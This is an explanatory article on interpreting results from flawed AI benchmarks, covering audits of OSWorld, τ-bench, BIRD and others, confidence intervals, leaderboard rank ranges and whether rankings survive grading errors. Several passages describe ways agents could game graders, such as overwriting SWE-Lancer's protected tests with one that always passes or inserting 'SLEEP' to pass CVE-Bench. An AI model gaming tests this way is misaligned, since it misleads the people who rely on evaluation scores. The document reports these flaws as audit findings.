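# How to read results from a flawed AI benchmark when choosing a system

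## What a benchmark score measures and how it goes wrong

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method for grading attempts at them. Developers use benchmarks to track progress, and other people use the published results to choose an AI system. The result is usually a success rate, the share of tasks that the grader marks as solved, which some leaderboards call accuracy or resolve rate. Many popular benchmarks have known faults, such as wrong answer keys, tests that accept bad work and tasks that nobody can complete. Someone comparing two systems on such a benchmark has to decide whether to discount the scores, trust only the ranking, choose the leader anyway or look for better evidence. That decision depends on how the scores are produced and what kind of error affects them.

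### From a task to a leaderboard

OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use from XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, is a good example. One of its 361 tasks is to duplicate the last two slides of a presentation. The model receives that instruction and a virtual machine (a simulated Linux computer) with the file already open. A model only produces text, so it needs a scaffold, the software that gives it prompts, tools and a loop in which to act. Epoch AI, a research group that runs and reviews benchmarks, explains that the scaffold shows the model the state of the machine, and the model responds with short Python commands that move the mouse or press keys. The model and scaffold together are the system, and one attempt at a task is a run.

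When the run ends, a grader decides whether the system solved the task. In OSWorld the grader is a small program that compares the final state of the machine with a target state and ignores the route taken. Other benchmarks use an answer key, a set of software tests or a second model acting as judge. In the simplest case the verdict is 1 for solved and 0 for not solved. If x₁ to xₙ are the verdicts on n tasks, the success rate is

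p = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

and a leaderboard lists systems in order of p.

Two scores on the same benchmark may come from different procedures. Epoch AI looked at four public code libraries that run GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, and found a different prompt template in each. Prompts matter little for recent models on a test with such a simple format, but scaffolds matter a lot on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, where changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. The company that hosts the model can also affect the score, because some hosts cut answers short or return errors that are counted as failures. Because of infrastructure trouble, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini. A success rate therefore describes one system in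 one setup, and a buyer who plans to use the same model in a different scaffold would, strictly, be using a different system.

### Task validity and outcome validity

A score can fail to track ability even when every system is tested with the same setup. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) name two conditions a sound benchmark must meet. Task validity holds when a system can solve a task if and only if it has the ability under test. Outcome validity holds when the grader marks a task as solved if and only if the system solved it.

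Task validity failed in OSWorld when a website changed. *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (XLANG Lab, 2025) reports that one task required exporting results from speedtest.net as a CSV file, and the site later removed that option, so no agent could complete the task, however skilled. Task validity can also fail in a system's favour. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could list the archive's contents and overwrite them without the password. An agent could therefore score 100% without doing any of the jobs by replacing the real tests with one that always passes.

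A question from WebArena, which tests agents on copies of working websites, shows a failure of outcome validity. The question asks how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's Logan airport. The answer in the key is 63 minutes. An agent answered 45 minutes of walking and 8 of driving, a total of 53, and the model used as judge marked the answer correct.

### The 2025 audit of ten benchmarks

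Zhu and colleagues turned the two conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a list of yes-or-no checks for benchmarks in which a system acts over many steps. They collected 17 such benchmarks, most of which leading developers had cited between January 2024 and March 2025, and scored ten openly available ones in detail. Seven of the ten had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

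The two sevens cover faults of very different weight. In the score tables, a single missed check is enough to put a benchmark on the list. MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, has a task-validity flaw only because its prompt leaves out the versions of tools such as Python and PyTorch, which is hardly in the same class as tests that an agent can overwrite. Cybench, a set of security challenges, passed every check on both kinds of validity. The reporting gaps are more uniform. Nine of the ten benchmarks came without any measure of statistical significance, and nine came without results for a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing. (The checklist also has advice for people choosing a system, which is to consult a confidence interval and not rely on the success rate alone.)

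In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark from the company Sierra, 38% of the airline tasks involve a request that the agent ought to refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The grader checks that the booking database is the same at the end as at the start. A trivial agent that returns an empty reply leaves the database unchanged, so it passes all of these tasks and scores 38%. That beats the 35% that Zhu and colleagues cite for an agent built on GPT-4o. On the retail tasks, the trivial agent scores 6%. Zhu and colleagues use this case to illustrate task validity in their introduction but score it under outcome validity in their tables. Both labels are reasonable, because an agent can pass these tasks without showing any ability and the grader cannot distinguish a reasoned refusal from silence.

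KernelBench tests how well models write GPU kernels, which are small programs that carry out one calculation on a graphics processor. The kernels are meant to run faster than the standard library, PyTorch. The grader runs each new kernel and a reference version on random inputs and compares the outputs. It varied the values in those inputs but not the shape of the arrays or their layout in memory, so a kernel that fails on other shapes could pass. Zhu and colleagues used the model o3-mini to look for flaws in a sample of kernels and write extra tests, checked those tests by hand, and ran them on a published collection of generated kernels. They found that the original grader had overstated the share of correct kernels by about 31 percentage points. That figure comes from one collection, and the overstatement might be smaller for kernels from a more careful system.

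In OSWorld, the error instead made scores too low. Changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome section, and Zhu and colleagues estimated that this lowered the section score of UI-TARS, then the best open-source agent on the benchmark, by 28 points. That is about the most any agent could have lost, since the broken tasks made up 28% of the section. A weak agent that would have failed those tasks anyway lost no points. This kind of uneven error, which affects some systems more than others, can change the order of a leaderboard as well as the scores.

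Zhu and colleagues found a similar problem in CVE-Bench, a security benchmark that some of them had helped build. For one type of attack, the grader checked whether the command SLEEP appeared in the database log, even if the database hadn't executed it. Agents could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query, which inflated performance by 32.5%.

### Errors in both directions

Benchmark flaws can lower scores as well as raise them, so a reader can't correct for them by marking every score down. WebArena has flaws of both kinds. Zhu and colleagues estimated that its graders overstate performance by 1.4% to 5.2%, partly because they accept answers buried in irrelevant text and, on some tasks, empty replies. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a human review of GPT-5.5's failed runs on 165 tasks from the same benchmark, under four setups.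 In each setup, the reviewers found between 9 and 14 tasks that the agent had completed but the grader had rejected, which lowered its score by 5.45 to 8.49 points. Typically, the answer was correct but in the wrong format, or the final check missed a successful change to a website.

The second result does not overturn the first. Gan and colleagues re-examined only failures, so their corrections could raise scores but not lower them, and they used a different agent and fewer tasks. Together, the two studies establish that false passes and false failures both occur in the same family of tasks, but they can't be combined to calculate the net error.

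The same mixture of errors appears in individual graders. Epoch AI's review of OSWorld describes a car-hire task whose grader requires a noon pickup time that isn't in the instruction. In another task, the user asks to zoom out a little on a spreadsheet, and the grader accepts any reduction, even to a useless 10%. Opposite errors like these can partly cancel in the average, making the total look more accurate than the individual verdicts.

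### Which of these benchmarks have changed

Zhu and colleagues limit their findings to the versions they tested, and several of the benchmarks have changed since. A score is hard to interpret unless you know which version of the benchmark it came from.

- XLANG Lab fixed more than 300 reported problems in OSWorld and released the result as OSWorld-Verified on 28 July 2025. Epoch AI's later review still found serious errors in about 10% of tasks, and found that about 10% depend on live websites. The maintainers had also kept editing the instructions, which muddies comparisons over time. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* page announces an OSWorld 2.0 on 26 June 2026, but that is a separate and harder benchmark, by Epoch AI's account, with 108 long tasks, and repairs nothing in the original.
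- For τ-bench, Sierra folded corrections to the airline, retail and telecom tasks into a new release, Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, many of them from outside audits. The original is still in circulation. Princeton's page on it, *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)*, counts known faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks and points readers to a subset without them.
- KernelBench has a version 0.1. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes repaired tasks and a wider choice of random inputs, though the wider choice is optional and the old inputs remain the default. Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, still lists KernelBench among the benchmarks that test each kernel at one fixed shape. A stricter extension, *KernelBench-Verified* (2026), tightened the correctness checks and timed kernels against a faster PyTorch setting. GPT-5.5's average speed relative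 to PyTorch fell from 1.43 times to 0.88 times, so kernels that had looked faster than the library came out slower.
- *WebArena Verified* is an audit of all 812 WebArena tasks with stricter matching of answers. It cut wrongly failed runs by about 11% for the one baseline agent tested.
- BIRD, which asks systems to turn questions into database queries, had its public development set reviewed by a team under five doctoral researchers. The dataset card, BIRD-SQL (2025), dates the update to 6 November 2025.

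### Sampling error and systematic error

All the faults so far cause systematic error. They push scores the same way every time, and adding more tasks or runs of the same kind does not reduce this error. Every score also has sampling error, which is chance variation from using a limited number of tasks. Even with a perfect grader, a system that would solve 80% of all tasks of some type might solve 78% of one set of 500 and 83% of another.

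The standard error gives the typical size of that chance variation. For a success rate p on n tasks, with one run per task, it is

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. For a score of 80% on 500 tasks, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 0.018, which gives a margin of 3.5 points and an interval from 76.5% to 83.5%. If one built intervals this way for many such sets of tasks, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. Halving the width takes four times as many tasks. With only 50 tasks, the size of the τ-bench airline set, the margin for a score of 80% is about 11 points.

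On a small benchmark, even sizeable score differences can be due to chance. When Epoch AI ran one model on GPQA-Diamond with different prompts and settings, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences were not statistically significant. This is consistent with the margin of error, which is nearly 6 points either way for a score of 77% on 198 questions.

The formula treats the tasks as independent draws from a larger pool of similar tasks. But benchmark authors often write many tasks from one template, and a system tends to pass or fail these together. 500 such tasks provide less information than 500 independent ones, so the true interval is wider than the calculated one. The formula is also a poor approximation for scores near 0% or 100%.

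More important for a flawed benchmark, the interval is calculated as if every grading decision were correct. It does not account for a wrong answer key, a dead website, or a scaffold that suits one model better than another. Nor does it show whether the tasks resemble the buyer's intended work. The do-nothing agent on τ-bench scores 38% on 50 airline tasks, with a 95% interval of roughly 24.5% to 51.5%, although it cannot serve a customer at all. Repeated runs would not expose the problem, because the agent passes the same tasks each time. If it scored the same on 5,000 tasks of the same kind, the interval would narrow to between 36.7% and 39.3%, but the score still would not measure the agent's ability to serve customers.

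## The case for reading intervals instead of single success rates

Zhu and colleagues recommend intervals even for flawed benchmarks, but ones that account for grading errors, which ordinary intervals don't. The researchers estimate how often the answer key is wrong, adjust the score for that, and build an interval around the adjusted score. In their view, a benchmark with known faults can still guide a choice as long as its users can see how far off the scores might be.

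### What developers should report

Zhu and colleagues doubt that developers can always remove every flaw, particularly when a second model or a set of tests judges the result, so the last part of their checklist covers reporting. Items R.1 to R.6 concern open data, protection against leaked answers and a clear statement of what the benchmark measures. Items R.7 to R.13 concern the remaining flaws and how to interpret the scores. The right-hand column below shows the tally of their verdicts on the ten benchmarks they audited.

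| Item | What developers should do | Benchmarks that passed (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| R.7 | Describe the steps taken to prevent, find and correct flaws | 8 |
| R.8 | Discuss in words how unavoidable flaws could affect results | 6 |
| R.9 | Estimate that effect in numbers | 3 |
| R.10 | Report statistical significance, for example with confidence intervals | 1 |
| R.11 | Tell users how to interpret results despite the flaws | 2 |
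| R.12 | Report a non-AI baseline, such as human experts | 6 |
| R.13 | Report a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing | 1 |

Most developers described how they tried to prevent errors, but few measured the errors that remained. The count of two benchmarks for R.11 is generous, because Cybench and MLE-bench earned the point for having no significant flaws to explain. The other eight benchmarks gave users no guidance.

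A developer who knows that some reference answers are wrong can estimate the effect on scores (R.9), publish a range (R.10) and tell people choosing a system how to use it (R.11). The baselines in R.12 and R.13 show what the two ends of the scale mean. On BIRD, a database expert scored 92.96% and a do-nothing agent scored 0%, so a system can't score points there by doing nothing. On τ-bench, a do-nothing agent scored 38%, and publishing that result would have warned readers immediately that some of a system's score might not reflect ability.

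### The model report for BIRD

Zhu and colleagues wrote a complete report for BIRD as an example. For each BIRD question, a system writes a query in SQL, the standard database language. The grader runs that query and a reference query and compares the results. The development set, the public part of the benchmark, has 1,534 questions.

This grader can go wrong when a question has more than one good answer or when the reference query is incorrect. For example, one question asks for the name, independence year and surface area of the country with the smallest population. If several countries tie, a query could reasonably return all of them or just one, so a correct query can fail because it doesn't match the reference. The model report also describes a check of 500 randomly chosen questions, in which 11.65% of the reference queries were incorrect. That figure comes from corrections by Arcwise,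 which also had a system on the leaderboard.

The report uses this error rate to adjust each score. If e is the answer-key error rate and p₀ is the published success rate, the adjusted rate is

μ = e + (1 − 2e)p₀

The formula assumes that a wrong reference always reverses the verdict and that the system passes the same share of questions whether the reference is right or wrong. It adds the system's passes on questions with a correct reference, (1 − e)p₀, to its failures on questions with a wrong reference, e(1 − p₀), which are really successes. Both assumptions are strong. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) reports that when researchers later corrected a sample of BIRD questions and re-scored 16 agents, some moved by as many as nine places.

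With N questions, the 95% interval is

μ ± 1.96 × √( μ(1 − μ) / N )

The leader, CHASE-SQL with Gemini, had a published score of 74.9%. Its adjusted rate and margin are

μ = 0.1165 + 0.767 × 0.749 = 0.691

margin = 1.96 × √( 0.691 × 0.309 / 1534 ) = 0.023

so the interval runs from 66.8% to 71.4%. The published score lies outside it. An ordinary interval around 74.9% would run from 72.7% to 77.1% and would not even overlap the adjusted one. If the adjustment is roughly right, the answer key distorted this score by more than sampling error is likely to, and an ordinary interval would have given a reader false confidence.

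Zhu and colleagues then worked out which ranks each system could hold. These are some of the 61 entries:

| System | Original rank | Published score | Adjusted interval | Possible rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHASE-SQL + Gemini | 1 | 74.9% | 66.8% to 71.4% | 1 to 13 |
| Contextual-SQL | 2 | 73.5% | 65.7% to 70.4% | 1 to 16 |
| OpenSearch-SQL-v2 + GPT-4o | 10 | 69.3% | 62.4% to 67.2% | 1 to 32 |
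| OmniSQL-7B | 13 | 69.0% | 62.2% to 67.0% | 1 to 33 |
| PB-SQL + GPT-4o | 14 | 68.6% | 61.9% to 66.7% | 2 to 34 |
| GPT-4 | 52 | 46.4% | 44.7% to 49.7% | 50 to 53 |
| T5-Base | 61 | 6.3% | 14.6% to 18.4% | 59 to 61 |

The leader's interval starts at 66.8%, and twelve other systems have intervals that reach above that point, so the leader could be as low as 13th. No system's interval lies entirely above that of the tenth-placed system, so the tenth could be first, though it could also be 32nd.

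Part of this spread comes from the adjustment. With an error rate of 11.65%, the formula shrinks every gap between two systems to about 77% of its published size and slightly widens the intervals near the top. The gap between first and second place falls from 1.4 points to 1.1. Without the adjustment, the intervals would have placed the leader between 1st and 7th. A higher error rate makes the top systems even harder to separate. *SALUS* (2026), a later audit with its own noise model, estimated that 37% of the development questions have errors. At that rate, systems less than 5.09 points apart cannot be distinguished at the 95% level, and the leader cannot be reliably separated from the next 20 systems.

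The ranges still rule out many systems. GPT-4 used alone could rank no higher than 50th, and T5-Base no higher than 59th. The ranges leave a shortlist of 13 systems that might be the best, and a buyer can choose among them on price, speed or privacy. OmniSQL-7B is on that list, but a buyer who looked only at first place would have missed it because its published score is 5.9 points below the leader's. Its name suggests it has only seven billion parameters, which would make it far cheaper to run than a large commercial model.

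For R.11, the report advises users not to "rely on the success rate alone" when making decisions or selecting models, and to use the interval "as a reference". This advice is fairly mild, since it doesn't forbid choosing the top scorer or treat systems with overlapping intervals as equal.

### Why a fixed set of questions is still a sample

Every system on the BIRD leaderboard faced the same 1,534 questions, and its score is an exact count of the ones it answered correctly. But a buyer will ask different questions, and wants to know how skilled the system is in general. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool, so the score only estimates that skill and needs a margin of error.

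Miller, who works at Anthropic, gives an example with two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on MATH, which has 5,000 mathematics problems. Dreadnought leads by 3.1 points on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and by 2.7 points on MGSM, which has 2,500 school mathematics questions in several languages. Dreadnought seems the better choice because it leads on two of the three benchmarks, both by wider margins.

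On HumanEval, the 95% interval for the difference between the two systems runs from 7.2 points in Dreadnought's favour to 1.0 point in Galleon's. On MGSM, it runs from 6.1 points in Dreadnought's favour to 0.7 in Galleon's. Only the MATH interval excludes zero, running from 1.2 to 3.8 points in Galleon's favour. So although Dreadnought wins on more benchmarks, the only difference that chance does not easily explain favours Galleon. The scores are fictional, but the benchmarks and their sizes are real, and a buyer could easily see this pattern in a published table.

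MGSM's interval is wide for a test with 2,500 questions because the test consists of 250 questions, each in several translations, and results on translations of the same question are not independent. DROP, a reading test, also groups its questions, with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. When Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic's models on DROP, allowing for the grouping roughly tripled the figure, from 0.44 to 1.34.

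Zhu and colleagues gave no error bars for their own experiments, arguing that a rerun would produce identical numbers. That is reasonable for a count of broken tasks in a fixed benchmark, but less convincing for the 31-point overstatement on KernelBench, which came from a single collection of kernels.

### League tables of schools and hospitals

Statisticians debated whether comparisons of public services should include intervals long before AI leaderboards existed. In the 1990s the British government began publishing school exam results, which newspapers turned into league tables, and people were starting to compare hospitals in the same way. Harvey Goldstein and David Spiegelhalter (1996), in *League Tables and Their Limitations*, argued that such comparisons should give intervals for both the scores and the ranks.

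A rank can be much less stable than the score behind it. If twenty schools have nearly the same results, a few pupils having a bad day can move one school a dozen places. The order in the middle of the table may be mostly chance, even though giving each school its own number makes the table look precise. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter showed that the intervals around ranks were often too wide to tell many of the institutions apart.

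They also wanted adjustments for intake. A school may do well because its pupils were already ahead when they arrived, and a hospital may have a high death rate because it takes the sickest patients. More pupils or patients won't remove this bias, so a fair comparison requires adjusting for it before calculating an interval. The BIRD report similarly adjusts for the answer key first and then calculates an interval. The parallel is limited, because schools differ in their intake, while the BIRD formula applies one error rate to every system.

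### Leaderboards that publish a range of ranks

Miller credits Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena) with popularising confidence intervals on AI leaderboards. Visitors to the site compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the site converts the votes into a rating for each model, not a success rate. The company has published the code for these calculations as *Arena-Rank*, so outsiders can compute the ratings and their 95% intervals themselves.

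For a long time the site let models share a rank. A model's rank was one plus the number of models whose intervals lay entirely above its own, so several models could be joint first. LMArena announced a new method on 14 November 2025. Under the rule that Arena now describes, each model has a raw rank, which simply follows the ratings and allows no ties, and a rank spread, which gives its best and worst possible rank:

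best rank = 1 + the number of models whose lower end is above this model's upper end

worst rank = 1 + the number of other models whose upper end is above this model's lower end

The ranges in the BIRD report fit the same rule. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records no change to the rule between late April and late October 2026.

In a table from mid-November 2026, Arena rated the first model 1526 ± 10 and the second 1522 ± 5, and gave both a rank spread of 1 to 3. Further down, the number of votes visibly affected the spread. The model in 21st place had 132,181 votes and a spread of 13 to 31, while the model in 24th place, whose rating differed by just two points, had only 3,995 votes and a spread of 9 to 50. In another Arena table, where the leader had only 1,022 votes, the spread was 1 to 13 for first place and 1 to 26 for eighth.

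More votes narrow these ranges but don't remove bias. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from a new kind of comparison that interrupted ordinary chats, and found two biases in them. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage when the earlier replies in the chat came from a model by the same company. Arena added corrections for both to its rating model. As with BIRD, the interval makes sense only after correcting for known errors, and it doesn't account for errors that no one has found.

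A visitor can also miss the ranges, because the overview page from Arena (2026), dated 22 November, gives each model a single rank. It puts Gemini 4 Carbon 7 points above second place. Someone who reads only that page would see a clear winner, although the fuller table from a few days earlier left the top three positions undecided.

LLM Stats publishes only a cautious figure, μ − 3σ, where μ is a model's estimated skill and σ is the uncertainty of that estimate. Suppose one model has a μ of 30 and a σ of 2, and another has a μ of 27 and a σ of 0.5. Their published figures are 24 and 25.5, so the second model ranks higher. This protects users from overrating a new model after a short run of luck. But it also hides the best estimate, and a good model can rank low just because few people have tested it. Arena's pair of figures is more useful to a buyer because it shows both the likely order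 and how uncertain that order is.

*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) uses another method, which works for benchmarks with a success rate. It starts with a table that has one row per task and one column per system, then draws rows at random to make a new version of the benchmark. It does this 5,000 times for each benchmark to see how scores and ranks vary. Each row includes every system's result on a task, so the systems are always compared on the same tasks. This is better than checking whether separate intervals overlap, because they can overlap even when one system reliably beats the other on the same tasks. But the method doesn't check the recorded verdicts, so a wrong answer key distorts all 5,000 versions.

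### How often benchmarks come with intervals

Most benchmark papers don't report intervals. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 that introduced or substantially changed a language-model benchmark. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. That figure is approximate, since reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately in their answers overall, but it would have to be badly wrong for intervals to be normal practice.

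*FlyAOC* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for curating research on fruit flies, lists SWE-bench, WebArena, GAIA, AgentBench and OSWorld as influential agent benchmarks whose papers reported scores without formal intervals. It cites the cost of long runs and paid models. Cost is a good reason not to run every task ten times, but it doesn't explain why the papers left out intervals for the uncertainty that comes from sampling tasks. Those can be calculated from the score and the number of tasks, without extra runs.

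Some papers also leave out the data readers would need to estimate the uncertainty themselves. *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say* (2026) examines 23 papers on tools that find the cause of failures in large software systems. Seventeen tested the tools on more than one system, and all 17 gave separate scores for each system but not the uncertainty of those scores. The reviewers could check the released data for 21 papers, and none included the individual results for every method and dataset in the main comparison. Without those results, nobody else can compare two methods case by case. The 23 papers are a convenience sample from one narrow field, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

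There is less evidence on model releases. In 2024 Miller described an industry habit of printing the highest score in bold without testing whether the lead was statistically significant, and named Meta's report on Llama 3 as a recent exception. But he found that for tests that award partial credit, the report used a formula meant for pass-or-fail scores, which tends to make intervals too wide. It also did not account for groups of related questions, which probably made other intervals too narrow.

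Several benchmarks from 2026 do better. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), which tests models that interpret images and video, gives a 95% interval for every score and explains how to use the intervals. A two-point difference is meaningful on its task of locating an object from a description, but not on its task of verifying events. R.11 calls for this kind of guidance. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a benchmark of investment-banking work, goes through the checklist explicitly, noting that a do-nothing agent scores 0, that results vary little between repeated runs, and that scores only approximate how useful an agent would be.

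A score can vary little between runs and still be imprecise. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a coding benchmark with 100 tasks and five runs per task, therefore reports three kinds of uncertainty. Its main intervals reflect the choice of tasks. It also gives intervals for the average task-by-task difference between models and for the variation between the five runs, the last of which allow comparison with two other benchmarks. A task interval can be much wider than a run-to-run interval, and a buyer with different tasks in mind needs the wider one. For example, a system that passes the same 60 of 100 tasks on every run has a run-to-run interval of zero width, but its margin for the choice of tasks is nearly 10 points either way.

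When a developer publishes no interval, a reader can calculate the ordinary one from the score and the number of tasks, at least when the tasks are unrelated and graded pass or fail. The adjusted interval also requires the answer key's error rate. Someone has to estimate that rate by checking a sample of the answers by hand, so it will have its own margin of error.

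## The case for trusting the ranking but not the score

A reader who only wants to know which of two systems is better may not need the answer key's error rate. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, argues that a benchmark can get every score wrong and still put the systems in the right order. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he calls model rankings "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks". He writes that scores don't carry over from one dataset to another, even when the datasets are similar.

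Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), an interview with Hardt, describes his view that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable. He wants to explain why they drove so much progress anyway, and most of his evidence comes from image classification.

### ImageNet with new images

ImageNet is a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, and a model has to name the class of each one. By the late 2010s researchers had been tuning models against the same public test images for years, so high scores might have reflected familiarity with those images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked this by building a second test set. They took 10,000 new photographs from the original source, Flickr, had crowd workers check them under the original instructions, and ran existing models on them. Accuracy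 fell by about 11 to 14 points, but the order hardly changed:

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet Large | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet Large | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| Inception v3 | 78.0% | 66.1% | 23 | 24 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 65.3% | 30 | 30 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
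| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

The new images were probably a little harder. When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest of their candidate images, the models scored almost exactly as they had on the original test set. The extra difficulty affected all the models in much the same way and slightly widened the gaps between them, so a one-point difference on the old test set became about 1.1 points on the new one.

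The ranking was less reliable near the top. On the new images, the original leader dropped to third and the fourth-placed model rose to first, although their rounded scores were the same. They had been only 0.4 points apart on the original images, and the new scores have margins of error of about 0.9 points. The ranking reliably separated AlexNet from ResNet, but it couldn't show which of the top few models was best, which is usually what a buyer wants to know. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) relabelled the test images and similarly found that old and corrected scores tracked each other closely for the weaker half of the models but less closely near the top.

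The scoring rule seems to have little effect on how models rank. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), which reviews this evidence, notes that ImageNet rankings are largely the same whether a model gets one guess or five, though finer comparisons depend on the rule.

### A dataset built to be different

*ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024) is a much harsher test than new photographs of the same 1,000 classes. Its dataset matches ImageNet in size, with 1,000 classes and 1,000 images per class, but has little else in common with it. The classes are deliberately arbitrary and don't appear in ImageNet. The images come from a huge crawl of captioned web pictures, and software assigned each one to a class by comparing its caption with a dictionary definition. Nobody checked the labels, so many are wrong.

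Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine well-known model designs from scratch on the new data. They gave each design the same tuning budget, fixed in advance, to avoid tuning the designs toward their expected order. The designs ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracies ran from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the best design scored about 1.5 times as high as AlexNet on both.

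This is strong evidence that ImageNet led researchers to the right designs, but weaker evidence for a buyer. The nine designs are milestones from a decade of research, and their scores are mostly much further apart than those of the top entries on a current leaderboard. Salaudeen and Hardt list near-ties as a limitation of their method. They also warn against extending the result to benchmarks used to measure what a model can do. A researcher picking a design to build on may need only the order, but a buyer often has to decide whether the leader is worth twice the price, or whether any of the systems is good enough to work unsupervised, and both decisions require more than a ranking.

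### Why noise can leave the order intact

Suppose a system truly solves a share p of the tasks, and the grader gets each verdict wrong with the same probability e, whichever task it is and whichever system attempted it. The system gets credit when it solves a task and the grader is right, and also when it fails a task and the grader is wrong:

observed rate = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

For two systems with true rates p₁ and p₂, the first e cancels and leaves

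observed gap = (1 − 2e)(p₁ − p₂)

If e is below one half, the factor 1 − 2e is positive, so the gap shrinks but keeps its sign. With the 11.65% error rate from the BIRD report, the factor is 0.767. Systems that truly solve 80% and 75% of the tasks would score about 73.0% and 69.2% on average, so the true gap of 5 points would appear as 3.8.

The BIRD report lowers the leader's score from 74.9% to 69.1% by applying the same expression to the published score, as if wrong references were equally common among recorded passes and recorded failures. If they are instead equally common among real successes and real failures, we have to solve the equation above for p, which gives (0.749 − 0.1165) / 0.767, or 82.5%. The two estimates of the leader's ability differ by more than 13 points, but both methods leave the leaderboard in its published order. This is a good argument for Hardt's position, because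 a reader who can't tell which assumption is right can still use the ranking.

When answers are open-ended, a wrong reference answer usually causes a correct response to be marked wrong but seldom causes an incorrect one to be marked right. If a share e of the references is wrong, a system with true accuracy p scores roughly (1 − e)p. With e at 12%, a 5-point gap shrinks only to 4.4. Scores and gaps fall by the same factor, so the ratios between systems' scores stay the same. The same pattern appears on ImageNot, but label noise can't be the whole explanation there, because its classes and images also differ from ImageNet's.

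Grading errors that affect all systems equally still make close systems harder to tell apart. The gap between two systems' scores shrinks, but the chance variation around it stays about the same, because a wrong answer key flips both verdicts on a task and leaves the systems differing on the same number of tasks. A benchmark with error rate e separates two close systems about as well as a perfectly graded one with (1 − 2e)² times as many tasks. BIRD's 1,534 questions are therefore equivalent to about 900 perfectly graded ones, or about 100 if the error rate were 37%, as a later audit estimated.

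### When the errors are uneven

The case for trusting the ranking depends on the benchmark's errors affecting every system equally. Such errors can shrink a real lead but can't reverse it, so they don't explain τ-bench's result, in which an agent that did nothing scored higher than one built on GPT-4o.

Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don’t Label Twice*, give a more exact condition for two binary classifiers, which are models that choose between two answers. Tasks that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the gap. Let b be the share of tasks that only the better classifier gets right, with an answer-key error rate of e₁ on those tasks, and let w be the share that only the worse one gets right, with an error rate of e₂. On average,

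observed gap = (1 − 2e₁)b − (1 − 2e₂)w

Suppose only the better classifier is right on 12% of tasks (b) and only the worse one is right on 7% (w), for a true gap of 5 points. If the answer key is wrong on 11.65% of each group, the observed gap is 3.8 points, as before. If the key is wrong on 30% of the first group and 5% of the second, the observed gap is 0.4 × 12 − 0.9 × 7, or −1.5 points, which puts the worse classifier ahead.

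The better classifier keeps its expected lead whenever e₁ is no larger than e₂. Dorner and Hardt think this is usually true, because tasks the better classifier gets wrong tend to be hard for human labellers too. The condition can fail if the worse model trained on part of the test set and learned the answer key's mistakes. Adding tasks of the same kind then makes the wrong choice more likely. A buyer who sees only total scores cannot check the condition, and correcting answer keys has changed the order of some real leaderboards, including BIRD's.

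### More tasks or cleaner answers

Benchmark designers often pay several people to label each item and keep the majority answer. With a budget of 1,500 labels, they could label 500 items three times or 1,500 items once. In their main result, Dorner and Hardt proved that, for a large enough budget, labelling each item once gives the best chance of identifying the better of two classifiers, provided the errors don't favour the worse one.

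A rough calculation shows why. If each labeller is right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right 89.6% of the time. This raises the factor that shrinks the gap from 0.60 to 0.79, making the expected gap about 1.3 times as large. Using three times as many items instead helps more, because it cuts the chance error by a factor of √3, or about 1.7. Dorner and Hardt show that a majority of three can never make the gap more than 1.5 times as large, so the extra items help more at every level of labeller accuracy. Their proof covers only large budgets, but they also searched nearly five billion combinations of settings by computer, including small test sets, and single labels did better in all of them.

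So a large benchmark with rough labels can rank systems more reliably than a small, carefully checked one. Dorner and Hardt make exceptions for cases where the exact accuracy matters or where new items are expensive, as they are for many agent benchmarks. On a benchmark like OSWorld, checking an existing task twice may well be cheaper than building another. The theorem also covers only questions with two possible answers, and extending it to more is an open problem.

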